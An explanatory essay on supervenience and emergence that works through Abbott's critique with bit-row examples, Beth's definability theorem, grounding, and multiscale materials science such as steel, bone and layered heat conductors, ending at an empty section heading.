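# Supervenience, autonomous systems and the difficulty of defining emergence

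## Supervenience, emergence and levels of description

A hurricane draws in warm, moist air at the surface of the sea and releases it higher up, so the air and water inside it keep changing. The molecules inside it on Monday may have scattered across the ocean by Friday, while the hurricane has gone somewhere else. Forecasters still follow it as one storm, with a position and a strength that change from day to day. Presumably facts about matter settle all of this, so that if every molecule of air and water were in the same place and moving in the same way, the storm would have to be the same too. But since the storm has no fixed set of molecules, this leaves open which lower-level facts fix its state.

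In philosophy, supervenience is a relation between two sets of properties, a higher and a lower, in which nothing can differ in the higher set without differing in the lower. Emergence is the appearance of higher-level features that depend on lower-level ones but are in some sense novel or autonomous; philosophers and scientists disagree about what that sense is. Many of them have used supervenience to help explain emergence. In 2006 the computer scientist Russ Abbott argued in *Emergence Explained* that supervenience helps less than one would expect with things like hurricanes and organisms, because their matter keeps changing.

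### The definition and the force of "cannot"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the usual slogan for supervenience as "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference", where A is the higher set of properties and B the lower one, or base. In its example, a perfect forger copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy differs from the original in authorship and would fetch much less at auction, but the arrangement of colours and shapes on the canvas has to be the same, because nobody can alter a patch of blue without altering something in the paint. The arrangement of colours therefore supervenes on the microphysical properties of the canvas, while the authorship and the price do not.

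The word "cannot" makes a supervenience claim stronger than a report that no two things happen to differ in A while matching in B, because it means that such a pair is impossible. There are different grades of impossibility, and the two that matter most here are easy to distinguish by example.

Some supervenience holds with logical or metaphysical necessity. For example, two perfect spheres cannot differ in surface area without differing in volume, because a sphere of volume V has a surface area equal to the cube root of 36πV² whatever the laws of nature are. (Some philosophers separate logical from metaphysical necessity, but the encyclopedia treats them as equally strong.) Other supervenience holds with nomological necessity, that is, necessity given the laws of nature. The Wiedemann-Franz law ties a metal's electrical conductivity to its thermal conductivity, so at a given temperature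 two metals cannot differ in one without differing in the other. If the laws of nature could have been different, there could have been a metal that did not fit this relation.

The best-known dispute about the strength of supervenience concerns consciousness. Almost everyone accepts that, under the actual laws of nature, a physical duplicate of a conscious person would be conscious. Even a dualist, who thinks the mind is not physical, can accept this. The philosopher David Chalmers nevertheless holds that a duplicate with no experience, a "zombie", is metaphysically possible, and his opponents deny it. Both sides accept that the mental supervenes on the physical, and they disagree only about whether a mental difference without a physical difference is metaphysically impossible or just ruled out by the laws of nature.

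Abbott avoids the issue. He notes that some definitions require the mismatched pair to be impossible and others only that it never occurs, and he adopts a rule of thumb from particle physics that whatever can happen will. This is probably harmless for his purposes, since hardly anyone doubts that the physics of air and water determines the weather, at least in the weaker, law-governed sense, and the difficulty with a hurricane is deciding what belongs in the base.

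### Where the term comes from

The word "supervene" entered the literature on emergence early, but with another meaning. C. Lloyd Morgan was one of the British emergentists, a group of early twentieth-century thinkers who held that life and mind are new qualities of material systems and need no separate life force to explain them. In *Emergent Evolution* (1923), he distinguished "resultants" from "emergents". When carbon combines with sulphur, the weight of the compound is a resultant because it is the sum of the parts' weights, and a chemist could have calculated it beforehand. Some of the compound's other properties are emergents, which Morgan thought nobody could have predicted before observing an instance. He wrote that new relations "supervene" as matter, life and mind appear in turn.

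The philosopher Jaegwon Kim (2009), in *Supervenient and Yet Not Deducible*, quotes this passage and points out that Morgan was using the word in its ordinary sense, roughly "occur later" or "follow upon". In that sense, a fever supervenes on an injury as something further and perhaps unexpected. The modern technical sense is almost the opposite, since a supervening property is automatically present once the base is in place. The shared word can therefore mislead readers of the older emergentists into assuming that they meant the same thing.

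The technical sense of "supervenience" came out of ethics. G. E. Moore stated the idea in 1922 without using the word, and R. M. Hare used the word in 1952 for the relation between moral and natural properties. Hare later recalled that philosophers in Oxford had already talked this way in the 1940s, though he could not remember who. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. If a second act were exactly like the first in the sum, the method, the customers' trust and all the consequences, it seems that it could not be right.

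Donald Davidson brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in *Mental Events* (1970). He held that every mental event is also a physical event, but that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. He used supervenience to express how the mental still depends on the physical, meaning that two events cannot be alike in every physical respect and differ in some mental respect. He added that this dependence does not entail that the mental is reducible to the physical by law or definition. If it did, he argued, moral properties would also be reducible to descriptive ones, and he saw good reason to think they are not.

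This combination of dependence without reduction led to much of the later work on supervenience. From the early 1980s, Terence Horgan, Kim, David Lewis and others studied the relation for its own sake and distinguished several versions of it, some of which compare individual things and others whole possible worlds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science dates the heyday of supervenience from the 1970s to the early 2000s, after which many philosophers turned to other ways of expressing dependence. Abbott was writing just as that period ended.

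### Why supervenience seemed to suit emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, uses two hallmarks to help organize the competing notions of emergence. Emergent phenomena depend on underlying processes but are also autonomous from them. Bedau admits that both hallmarks are vague, and he treats any way of meeting both as a candidate notion of emergence. He also thinks they explain why the subject is so contentious, since viewing something as both dependent and autonomous seems like viewing it as both transparent and opaque.

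Dependence and autonomy seem less strange together in a concrete case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* observes that a tornado depends at any moment on the dust, debris and smaller things that make it up. Yet its identity does not depend on any particular one of them, and a person can understand tornadoes rather well without knowing any particle physics.

Supervenience seemed the natural way to state the first hallmark. It means that the lower level fixes the higher, but it leaves open whether higher-level features can be defined or deduced from below, so it is compatible with the second hallmark. The difference in modal force was also useful. In accounts of weak emergence, which are compatible with the view that physical facts fix everything, the base usually necessitates the emergent feature metaphysically. In accounts of strong emergence, which posit fundamentally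 new powers in complex things, it usually does so only given the laws of nature.

Kim (2006), in *Emergence*, goes further and makes supervenience a necessary condition for emergence. If pain emerges from a certain configuration of neural events, it should occur again whenever exactly the same configuration occurs. Otherwise there would be no reason to say that the pain emerged from that configuration and not from some other, and pain would be scattered at random over neural states. Similarly, if being alive is an emergent property, then without supervenience two mice could be identical molecule for molecule even though one was alive and the other was not. Kim allows a looser version in which the base fixes only the probability of the emergent property, provided that the probability follows from a law.

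History largely supports Kim. The British emergentist C. D. Broad wrote in 1925 that the properties of silver chloride are "completely determined" by those of silver and chlorine, in the sense that the same properties appear whenever the two combine in the right proportions and relations. He thus accepted what is now called supervenience, but he also thought that nobody could deduce those properties from silver and chlorine taken separately. Some recent defenders of emergence reject supervenience as a condition. Kim lists several, including Paul Humphreys and Michael Silberstein, and calls their departure from the tradition unwise. Others leave it out of the definition. *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (Butterfield 2011), for example, defines emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust relative to some comparison class.

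Kim's argument makes a good case that an emergent feature needs some regular tie to what it emerges from, but it doesn't show how to choose that base. The choice seems easy for pain, because the brain is in some state at the time, but it takes more thought for a storm whose air has all been replaced since last week.

### Multiple realisability and scale

Autonomy, the second hallmark, often comes from multiple realisability, which means that many different lower-level arrangements can produce the same higher-level property. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom Abbott quotes, liked to use mousetraps as an example. A trap may work by a spring or in another way, but it counts as a mousetrap as long as it meets the specification "live mouse in, dead mouse out". Mountains consist of many kinds of rock, but geologists can still generalise about mountains. Two people may have the same kind of headache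 with somewhat different brain activity.

None of this conflicts with supervenience, which rules out one base having two different higher-level outcomes but allows many bases to have the same outcome. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science advises reading most supervenience claims as if they ended with "and not vice versa". Why so many different arrangements should lead to the same stable behaviour is a separate question, and Fodor admitted that he had no idea. A hurricane differs slightly from a mousetrap because its different realisations follow one another within a single storm, whereas those of a mousetrap are usually found in different traps.

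A multi-scale system is one whose behaviour people describe, and have to explain, at more than one scale of size or time. In a hurricane, water condenses into tiny droplets, and the heat this releases helps to drive a circulation hundreds of kilometres across. Which level counts as "micro" and which as "macro" depends on the question. As Bedau notes, a cell is the macro level for someone studying the molecules inside it and the micro level for someone studying the whole organism. Abbott remarks that "multiscale" has come into favour because it sounds less mysterious than "emergence", but he thinks the more scientific-sounding term has not brought a clearer understanding.

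### Two kinds of autonomy

The word "autonomous" does two jobs in this literature, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

A level of description is autonomous when people can state and use its regularities without knowing the details below. Fodor claimed this autonomy for the special sciences, roughly every science other than physics. The physicist Philip Anderson held a similar view while calling himself a reductionist. He thought that the fundamental laws govern everything but that each level of complexity needs new laws and concepts, and Abbott sides with him.

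Abbott proposes that an entity, meaning a thing in the world, is autonomous to the extent that it shapes how outside forces affect it. He departs from the ordinary idea that an autonomous thing directs itself and escapes outside control, because nothing escapes the laws of physics. He connects his definition with dissipative structures, which are ordered patterns that exist only while energy flows through them, such as the convection cells that form in a liquid heated on one side and cooled on the other. For Abbott, an autonomous entity is a self-perpetuating region of reduced entropy (roughly, one more orderly than its surroundings) that uses a flow of energy according to its own design.

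A hurricane meets the definition without being alive. In Abbott's simplified account, a pressure difference between the sea surface and the upper atmosphere makes moist air rise. The moisture condenses in the cold air above and releases heat, which warms the air, lowers the pressure and so maintains the pressure difference. Organisms also meet the definition, and Abbott thinks families and corporations do too.

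Either kind of autonomy can occur without the other. Geologists' generalisations about mountains may be autonomous in Fodor's sense, but a mountain does not take in energy to maintain itself, and its rock mostly stays where it is. The physicist Steven Weinberg denied that weather has any laws logically independent of the principles of physics. Even if he is right, a hurricane is still an autonomous entity by Abbott's definition.

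Abbott argues that supervenience is somewhat useful for analysing multi-scale phenomena, but that for autonomous entities it is "not as useful as one might have hoped". He gives this limitation as one reason why emergence has been so hard to define.

Abbott's complaint is about the usefulness of supervenience, and he does not deny that it holds between the sciences and physics. He accepts that whatever happens at the most fundamental level has no more than one manifestation at any higher level. Finding a base, however large, on which the hurricane supervenes would therefore not answer him unless that base also helped somebody understand the storm.

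## What a supervenience claim says about a system, and what it leaves out

Abbott introduces supervenience with a row of five bits, each on or off. The row always has the same parts, so it is clear what belongs in the base, unlike with a hurricane, whose parts change. Some of the limits of supervenience appear even in this simple case.

### A function from micro-states to macro-values

The base in Abbott's example consists of five statements, "bit 1 is on" through "bit 5 is on". The higher-level statements describe the row of bits as a whole, for example that an even number of bits is on, or that no two successive bits are on. Which base statements are true determines the row's micro-state, meaning its full lower-level description at a given moment. Each bit is either on or off, so there are 2⁵ = 32 micro-states.

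The statement "An even number of bits is on" supervenes on the five base statements, because the settings of the five bits determine whether it is true. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off, the statement is true of the row 11011, which has four bits on, and false of 11111, which has five. Abbott then removes the statement about bit 3 from the base. The four remaining statements are true of both rows, so the rows now match in the base. They still differ in parity (whether the number of bits on is even or odd), and one such pair is enough to show that parity does not supervene on the smaller base.

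For a single system, a higher-level quantity M supervenes on the micro-state exactly when M is a function of the micro-state, meaning that each micro-state gives exactly one value of M. If M supervenes, it has the same value every time the system is in micro-state x. If we write that value as f(x), then M = f(x) always holds. Conversely, if M = f(x), then two occasions with the same x must have the same M, so M supervenes. Such a quantity is a macro-variable. Because the definition of supervenience uses the word "cannot", the inputs of f must include every micro-state the system could be in, even those it never enters.

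Such a function sorts the micro-states into groups. Parity puts 16 of the 32 rows in an "even" group and the other 16 in an "odd" group. Multiple realisability here means only that a group has more than one member, though it can sound mysterious when the example is pain or money.

*Extending List's Levels* (Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz 2019) builds on work by the philosopher Christian List and uses functions to relate whole levels of description. Each level is a set of possible worlds described in that level's terms, and a higher level supervenes on a lower one when a function assigns each lower-level world a single higher-level world. If one function leads from physics to chemistry and another from chemistry to biology, applying them in turn leads from physics to biology. The paper also allows the function to have no output for some lower-level worlds. The chemistry of Venus's atmosphere,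 for example, presumably determines no biological facts except that there aren't any. Similarly, most states of the Earth's atmosphere contain no hurricane, so they have no value for "the central pressure of the hurricane".

### Counting what supervenes

Parity is one way of sorting the 32 micro-states into "yes" and "no". Every other way of sorting them also defines a property, and all of these properties supervene on the five bits because each gives exactly one answer for each state. With two possible answers for each of the 32 states, there are 2³², or 4,294,967,296, such properties.

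Some of these properties are useful. Engineers use parity to detect errors in stored data, because flipping any single bit changes it. Others, such as the property that only the rows 00101, 01110 and 11000 have, supervene on the bits exactly as parity does, but nobody has any reason to keep track of them. Larger systems have far more of these useless properties. With n bits there are 2ⁿ micro-states and 2 to the power 2ⁿ properties, so for ten bits the number of properties has 309 digits.

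Far fewer properties supervene when the base is incomplete. Without bit 3, the base distinguishes only 16 states, and only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 of the 4.3 billion properties still supervene on it. A supervenience claim therefore puts a strong condition on the base, but once the base is complete it puts hardly any condition on the higher-level properties, so we can't use it to decide which macro-variables are worth having.

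One reason is that supervenience compares states at a time and leaves out how one state leads to the next. Suppose that at every tick of a clock each bit's setting moves one place to the right, and the last bit's setting moves to the front. Parity then never changes, so somebody who knows the parity now can predict it at the next tick without knowing anything else about the row. The rows 01010 and 00000 both lack the junk property now, but 01010 will have it at the next tick, when it becomes 00101, while 00000 will never have it. Somebody who knows only that the property is absent therefore cannot predict whether it will be absent at the next tick. Both properties are functions of the micro-state, but only parity can be predicted from its own present value.

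A defender of supervenience can answer that nobody meant it to choose among variables. Butterfield treats that choice as a separate and very general problem. He suggests that good variables may be few in number, have equations that do not involve other variables, be easy to calculate with, suit the problem, or hint at another theory, and that finding them can take imagination and luck. This answer is fair, but it concedes most of Abbott's point. A meteorologist who learns that the weather supervenes on the molecules of the air still has to find temperature and pressure among an enormous number of other functions of those molecules. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, whom Abbott quotes, sets two conditions for emergence. The higher-level variables must be functions of the lower-level ones, and they must also be more efficient to predict. Mathematical tests for good macro-variables are attempts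 to make this second kind of condition exact.

### Whether infinity is the trouble

Abbott suggests that the difficulty arises instead because supervenience works badly when the base is infinite. He imagines an endless row of bits, numbered from 1, and the statement that the prime-numbered bits are on and all the others are off. This statement supervenes on the whole set of base statements, but not on any smaller set. If the base omits bit 1,000, for example, the row with only the primes on matches the row that also has bit 1,000 on, although the statement is true of the first and false of the second. The same holds for any other bit.

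So one short statement supervenes on infinitely many others, and Abbott thinks that knowing this "doesn't buy us much". He compares it to describing a tapestry by listing its threads, which leaves out the picture.

The comparison is a good one, but it also applies to finite bases. In a row of five bits, the statement that exactly bits 2, 3 and 5 are on is true only of 01101, so changing any bit makes it false. It depends on the whole base, as the statement about all the primes does. Parity also depends on every bit, because changing any one of them changes it. But in an infinite row, the statement that bit 7 is on depends on only one bit. Whether a higher-level statement depends on the whole base therefore has little to do with whether the base is infinite.

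Comparing two ways of giving a function shows what the list of threads leaves out. A function can be given as a table that lists every micro-state with its output, or as a rule, such as "count the bits that are on and see whether the number is even". For five bits, a table of just the rows with an even number of bits on has 16 entries. For thirty bits it has 536,870,912, but the rule is the same length. The statement about primes also has a short rule, which is that bit n must be on if n is prime and off otherwise.

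Supervenience guarantees that a table exists, but not that there is a rule anyone could write down or understand. This problem already arises with five bits and gets worse as the system grows. Nobody could finish a table for infinitely many bits even in principle, but a table for every molecule in a storm would be just as unattainable in practice. Abbott says only that the trouble "may be related" to infinite domains, and the finite examples suggest that infinity makes an existing problem easier to see. Infinite domains also raise a separate question about definitions.

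### Infinitely long definitions and Beth's theorem

When the base is finite, every supervening property has an explicit definition in the terms of the base. Even parity for five bits, for example, can be defined by joining with "or" the complete descriptions of the 16 rows with an even number of 1s. Butterfield describes the same construction for supervenience in general, where a higher-level property is defined by joining with "or" the complete lower-level descriptions of everything that has it. Supervenience makes the definition correct, because two things with the same complete description cannot differ in the property. But if things can have the property in infinitely many ways, the definition is infinitely long, which is why philosophers have often thought of supervenience as a weaker kind of reduction that permits infinite definitions.

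Dewar and colleagues prove that a higher-level sentence can supervene on a base language without having a finite definition in it. Their base language has infinitely many basic sentences, P₀, P₁, P₂, ..., which combine through words like "and", "or" and "not". A higher-level sentence F is true when all the basic sentences are true, and false otherwise, so F supervenes on them. Suppose some finite sentence of the base language were equivalent to F. It would leave out at least one basic sentence, say P₇. If every basic sentence is true and we then make P₇ false, F becomes false, but the finite sentence stays true because it doesn't contain P₇, so the two are not equivalent. The same argument works for Abbott's primes.

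A condition on the function can restore finite definitions. Dewar (2018), in *Supervenience, Reduction, and Translation*, shows that for languages as simple as this one, topological constraints on supervenience are enough to guarantee reducibility. For a row of bits, the natural constraint is continuity, which means that finitely many bits always determine whether the higher-level statement is true. The statement about primes does not meet this condition, because a row can have every prime-numbered bit on and every other bit off for the first billion bits and still break the pattern later.

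A richer language can also make a finite definition possible. The rule "bit n is on exactly when n is prime" is finite, but it uses "for every n" and some arithmetic, which a plain list of bits does not provide. Butterfield and Isham (1998), in *On the Emergence of Time in Quantum Gravity*, make a similar point about physics. Logicians traditionally build definitions from a small stock of logical operations, whereas physicists naturally add derivatives, integrals and other mathematics. Whether a quantity has a finite definition therefore depends partly on which operations are allowed.

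In a large class of cases, supervenience is no weaker than finite definition. For example, if a theory has the basic terms "female" and "parent" and also contains the word "mother", an explicit definition of "mother" would be "female parent". Implicit definition, which is a form of supervenience, requires only that the theory, together with the facts about who is female and who is whose parent, determines who the mothers are. In 1953 the logician Evert Beth proved that whenever a theory in first-order logic implicitly defines a term, it also implies a finite explicit definition of that term. First-order logic is the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some" applied to individual things.

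The usual proof takes two copies of the theory, one using the word "mother" and the other replacing it with an invented word, "mother-star". Because the basic terms determine who is a mother, the two copies together entail that every mother is a mother-star. This can be proved from finitely many premises, so Craig's interpolation lemma guarantees a formula that follows from being a mother according to the first copy, entails being a mother-star according to the second, and uses only the words the copies share, which are the basic terms. Since "mother-star" is just "mother" under another name, this formula is an explicit definition of "mother".

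Beth's theorem does not apply to the example in which F has no finite definition. The theorem requires the possible combinations of higher-level and lower-level facts to be exactly those that satisfy some set of first-order sentences. In the example, the one impossible combination is that every basic sentence is true and F is false. No set of finite sentences can exclude only this combination, because each sentence mentions only some of the basic ones and so cannot distinguish it from a permitted combination in which an unmentioned basic sentence is false. Dewar and colleagues explain that, for physics and psychology, the condition means that there is a joint theory that permits all the possible combinations of physical and psychological facts and no others. They consider this a reasonably strong assumption.

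Butterfield thinks that the philosophical literature has badly neglected Beth's theorem, and he sees two ways to keep treating supervenience as weaker than reduction. The first is to accept that finite definitions exist but to require more of a reduction, for example that the definition be short or in some way unified. The theorem sets no limit on a definition's length, so someone who feels sure that no physical formula defines "well-composed" for pictures may be wrong, since the formula might run to a billion pages.

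The second way, which Butterfield takes from the philosophers Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Thompson, is to deny that the conditions hold in science. First-order theories that include arithmetic also have unintended interpretations, in which the "numbers" include extra objects beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Excluding these is reasonable when asking what is scientifically possible, and Beth's theorem then no longer applies. Hellman and Thompson's clearest example is truth in arithmetic. The ordinary meanings of "zero", "successor", "plus" and "times" determine which sentences of arithmetic are true, but Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the true ones. Supervenience therefore holds here without any finite definition. Butterfield adds that truth in arithmetic is not a novel property in the sense that emergence requires, so one cannot define emergence as supervenience without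 reduction.

Even infinitely long definitions may not always be available. Frank Jackson and Robert Stalnaker had argued that they are, including for global supervenience, which compares whole possible worlds. In this version, any one-to-one matching between the contents of two worlds that preserves the lower-level properties and relations must also preserve the higher-level ones. Leuenberger (2018), in *Global Supervenience Without Reducibility*, found that their argument needs a hidden premise, that there is an upper limit to how many things a possible world can contain. This premise looks doubtful, because if there could be one electron, it seems there could be any number of duplicates, including any infinite number.

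Leuenberger introduces a counterexample with a simpler case about knives and forks. First-order logic can express that there are 17 knives and 17 forks on a table, or that there are 18 of each, but it cannot join all such claims with "or", because there are infinitely many. A language that allows infinitely long sentences can join them. But the counterexample itself concerns a relation that holds only when two orderings match, and the orderings can have any infinite size. There are too many sizes to collect into a set, so not even an infinitely long sentence can cover them all, although the relation still supervenes.

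These results matter for the metaphysics of mind and morals, but much less for storms. Leuenberger grants that if the laws of nature limit the size of the relevant worlds, an infinitary definition exists. For Abbott's question, it makes little difference whether the definition of a hurricane in terms of molecules is infinitely long or a billion pages long, because nobody could forecast with either. The short definitions physicists have for some higher-level quantities come from averaging and taking limits, not from supervenience alone.

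### Dependence, explanation and grounding

Philosophers have raised several objections to supervenience that do not concern complex systems. The first is that supervenience and dependence have different logical properties. If chemistry depends on physics, presumably physics does not depend on chemistry in the same way, and nothing depends on itself. But every set of properties supervenes on itself, because no two things can differ in those properties without differing in them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that a circle's area and radius supervene on each other, even though they cannot each make the other what it is.

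The usual repair is to add "and not vice versa". This deals with the circle, but it does not answer a second complaint, that anything that could not have been otherwise supervenes on everything. In the same encyclopedia's example, the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether Sara is wearing a black T-shirt, because the arithmetic cannot differ at all, and so cannot differ without a difference in the T-shirt. Whether she is wearing the T-shirt does not supervene on the arithmetic, since she could have worn something else. The supervenience therefore runs only one way, as the repair requires, yet nobody thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because of what Sara is wearing.

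The T-shirt case is a constant function, which gives the same output for every input. Two of the 4.3 billion properties of the five bits are constant in this way: having at most five bits on, which is true of every row, and having six bits on, which is true of none. Both supervene on any base. This complaint matters little to someone studying a real system, because hurricanes vary in strength and a scientist can ignore quantities that never change. It is a serious objection only to the idea that dependence consists in supervenience.

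For emergence, the most important complaint about supervenience is that it does not explain anything. The philosopher Simon Blackburn wrote in 1984 that supervenience is "usually quite uninteresting by itself", and that the interesting question is why it holds. Kim, who did as much as anyone to develop the notion, came to similar conclusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a supervenience claim describes a pattern in how certain properties vary together, but leaves open why they do and what sort of dependence is involved.

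The history of ethics shows how much a supervenience claim leaves open. Moore thought that moral properties were real and entirely different from natural ones, while Hare denied that there were any moral properties in the world to describe. As Butterfield notes, both could accept that the moral supervenes on the natural. Since such opposed theories can share this claim, it can hardly be an account of how the moral and the natural are related.

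Many supervenience claims do have explanations, sometimes very simple ones, but the explanation comes from something other than the supervenience claim, such as a definition or a law. Somebody who learned only that the supervenience holds would not learn why it holds. Parity supervenes on the bits because parity is a fact about how many of them are on. Being water supervenes on being H₂O because they are the same property. Electrical conductivity supervenes on thermal conductivity because of a law of nature. William Lycan coined the word "superdupervenience" for supervenience that comes with an explanation, and Horgan used it in the title of a well-known 1993 article.

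Dissatisfaction of this kind led many philosophers in the 2000s to replace supervenience with grounding. One fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first. For example, the fact that bits 1, 2, 4 and 5 are on and bit 3 is off grounds the fact that an even number of bits is on. Most defenders of grounding hold that it runs in only one direction and that nothing grounds itself. Grounding also requires the first fact to be relevant to the second, so facts about Sara's T-shirt do not ground any facts of arithmetic. It is supposed to give the explanation that supervenience leaves out, because it is meant to be the relation that "in virtue of" expresses.

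The philosopher Jessica Wilson is a prominent critic of grounding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her among those who question whether grounding has to run in one direction. Her main objection, in the 2014 article "No Work for a Theory of Grounding", is that a bare claim of grounding leaves too much open, including whether the grounded thing is distinct from what grounds it and whether it has any effects of its own. To answer such questions, a philosopher has to name a more specific relation, such as identity, being a part of something, or filling a functional role, and Wilson argues that grounding then adds nothing further.

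Defenders of grounding can reply that the specific relations have something in common that is worth naming. Either way, grounding does not help us choose macro-variables. If the settings of the bits ground the parity of the row, they also ground whether it has the junk property, and whether it has nearly any of the other 4.3 billion properties. A theory of grounding may give a fuller account of how a hurricane is related to its molecules, but a forecaster would still need some other way to find the quantities worth measuring.

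### What supervenience rules out

Supervenience has one definite use, which is to rule out higher-level differences without a lower-level difference. We can therefore use it to discover that a base is incomplete. Diamond and graphite are both made of carbon, but diamond is far harder. This means hardness does not supervene on chemical composition, and a chemist who wants to explain it has to add something to the base, such as the arrangement of the atoms.

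Supervenience also gives a quick way to refute claims of reduction. Philosophers disagree about what reduction is, but they agree that it requires supervenience. If two things match in the proposed base but differ in the higher-level property, that property does not reduce to that base, and there is no need to examine each proposed definition.

This test can show that a base is too small, but not that it contains more than it needs, because a sufficient base stays sufficient whatever is added to it. Parity supervenes on the five bits, and it would still supervene if the base also included an unrelated sixth bit or the colour of the table underneath. A scientist can therefore always make supervenience hold by adding more to the base, but supervenience alone doesn't show which additions were relevant.

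## How scales are connected in physics and materials science

An engineer planning a railway needs to know how far a steel rail will bend under a train. The bending supervenes on the rail's atoms, but a metre of rail contains more than 10²⁶ of them, and the engineer works with a few measured numbers. Physicists and materials scientists have methods for connecting the atomic description to the engineer's, and these methods show what someone must know to move from one scale to another.

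The philosopher Robert Batterman has brought such methods into the debate about emergence. *The Tyranny of Scales* (Batterman 2011) starts from the fact that scientists have good models of materials at very small and very large scales but often find it hard to relate them. Designing a new steel can involve structures whose sizes differ by a factor of ten billion. The mathematics differs too, since a model of a crystal treats the atoms one by one, while the equations for a beam treat the steel as continuous.

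### Structure between the atoms and the beam

Under a modest load, a steel beam stretches in proportion to the force, like a spring. Young's modulus measures the steel's stiffness. It is the force per unit area divided by the fraction by which the steel lengthens. Engineers usually find the modulus by experiment. A physicist might hope to calculate it instead by scaling up from a small patch of the iron crystal.

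In *Steel and bone*, Batterman and Green argue that this gives wrong estimates, because the patch leaves out structures larger than atoms and smaller than the beam, such as tiny cracks and the boundaries between crystal grains. Stiffness is not the most striking example, since most ordinary steels have about the same Young's modulus. But a single crystal of iron is roughly twice as stiff in some directions as in others, so the physicist still has to know how the grains are oriented.

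Resistance to breaking depends much more on intermediate structure, such as dislocations, which are places where the rows of atoms in a crystal fail to line up. Dislocations can travel through the metal. Franklin (2021), in *How the Reductionist Should Respond to the Multiscale Argument*, draws on the philosopher Mark Wilson to explain why they matter in steel rails. A model that treated the steel as a perfectly regular crystal would make it far more brittle than it is. In a real rail, a blow sets dislocations moving, and their motion absorbs energy that might otherwise break the bonds between atoms. The steel may still be brittle if the dislocations run into cementite, a hard compound of iron and carbon that they cannot cross.

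Bone provides a similar example. Doctors can measure its density, but Batterman and Green report that much of the increase in fractures with age is independent of density. Spongy bone consists of a network of small struts, and a more open network breaks more easily even at the same density. (Calculation from below can still succeed for some properties. Batterman and Green cite a five-step procedure that predicts the stiffness of bone from the proportions of its ingredients.)

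A reductionist can reply that cracks, dislocations and struts are arrangements of atoms, so a complete list of the atoms' positions would include them. This is true, and it is why supervenience holds. The mistake was to assume that the rest of the beam resembles one small patch. But the list would not show which arrangements matter, and some quantities are not well defined until somebody chooses a scale. *Length scales and alloys of iron* (Bhadeshia, 2019) points out that many of the structures inside steel have rough surfaces, so the area of internal boundary in a given volume depends on the resolution of the measurement. The atoms determine the area at each resolution, but the metallurgist has to decide which resolution to use.

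Materials scientists deal with intermediate structure by choosing a representative volume, a piece of the material large enough to contain a typical sample of the grains, cracks or fibres, but small enough to count as a single point in the equations for the whole beam. In a fine metal powder a tenth of a millimetre may be enough, while an earth dam full of stones may need tens of metres. They then look for a uniform material that would respond to loads in the same way as the uneven one, and use its properties in the large-scale equations. This step, called homogenisation, involves a kind of averaging that depends on the geometry.

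### Heat in a layered material

Suppose a solid is made of alternating flat layers of two materials, all equally thick, so each material fills half the volume. One material has a thermal conductivity of 1 and the other 9, in suitable units. Thermal conductivity is the rate of heat flow per unit area when the temperature falls by one degree per unit of length.

If heat flows along the layers, the temperature falls equally steeply in both materials. When it falls by one degree per unit of length, the poor conductor carries 1 unit of heat and the good conductor 9. The average is 5, so the layered material has an effective conductivity of 5.

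If heat flows steadily across the layers, the same amount passes through each one, because no heat builds up anywhere. The temperature must therefore fall nine times as steeply in the poor conductor as in the good one. If the average fall is one degree per unit of length, the temperature falls by 1.8 degrees per unit of length in the poor conductor and 0.2 in the good one. The heat flow is then 1.8 in both (1 × 1.8 and 9 × 0.2), so the effective conductivity is 1.8.

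The value along the layers is the ordinary average of 1 and 9, and the value across them is the harmonic mean, 2/(1/1 + 1/9). TU Delft's *Key concepts*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives these formulas as upper and lower bounds. The value for any other arrangement of equal volumes falls between them.

For heat flowing within a flat plate chequered with equal squares of the two materials, whose conductivities are 1 and 9, the effective conductivity K is exactly 3. In two dimensions, turning any pattern of heat flow through a right angle gives a possible pattern for a plate in which each conductivity k has become 9/k, and the effective conductivity becomes 9/K. Replacing k with 9/k swaps the 1s and the 9s, which is the same as shifting the chequered pattern by one square, so it leaves K unchanged. K therefore equals 9/K, which makes it 3.

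The full microstructure determines all these numbers, but calculating any of them requires knowing how the materials are arranged and which way the heat flows. The geometry also determines what kind of quantity to look for. A single number can't describe the conductivity of the layered material, because if the temperature falls at 45 degrees to the layers, the heat flows at only about 20 degrees to them. The conductivity has to relate the size and direction of the temperature gradient to the size and direction of the heat flow.

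Supervenience contributes something here, as it did with diamond and graphite. The layers and the chequered plate contain the same proportions of the two materials but conduct heat differently, so heat conduction does not supervene on the proportions alone. Batterman and Green describe a way to record what is missing by repeatedly dropping an imaginary line of fixed length into the material and noting how often both ends land in the same ingredient. If the line is as long as one layer is thick, both ends always land in the same ingredient when it lies along the layers and never do when it lies across them, although in both cases each end has an even chance of landing in either ingredient.

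A defender of supervenience could add that the effective conductivity supervenes on a small base, namely the geometry and the conductivities of the two ingredients. This is useful because it lets an engineer ignore everything else about the atoms. But physicists know this because they can solve the equations for heat flow. They could not have learned it from the claim that conductivity supervenes on all the atoms, which anyone can accept without solving any equations.

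The example also assumes that temperature, out of an enormous number of functions of the atoms, is worth measuring. Batterman's book *A Middle Way* (2021) offers a physical reason. As Julia Bursten explains in a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the methods he describes track conserved quantities at intermediate scales, in systems close to equilibrium. Energy is one such quantity. Collisions change the velocities of individual atoms almost at once, but they cannot destroy energy, so a warm patch disappears only as its energy moves elsewhere, which takes far longer. Batterman concludes that such quantities are more "natural" than those of the atoms. Bursten sympathises but finds the argument poorly connected to existing work on natural kinds. The physical reason is useful to scientists whether or not the argument about naturalness succeeds, and it concerns how quantities change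 over time, which a supervenience claim leaves out.

### Limits and infinite lists

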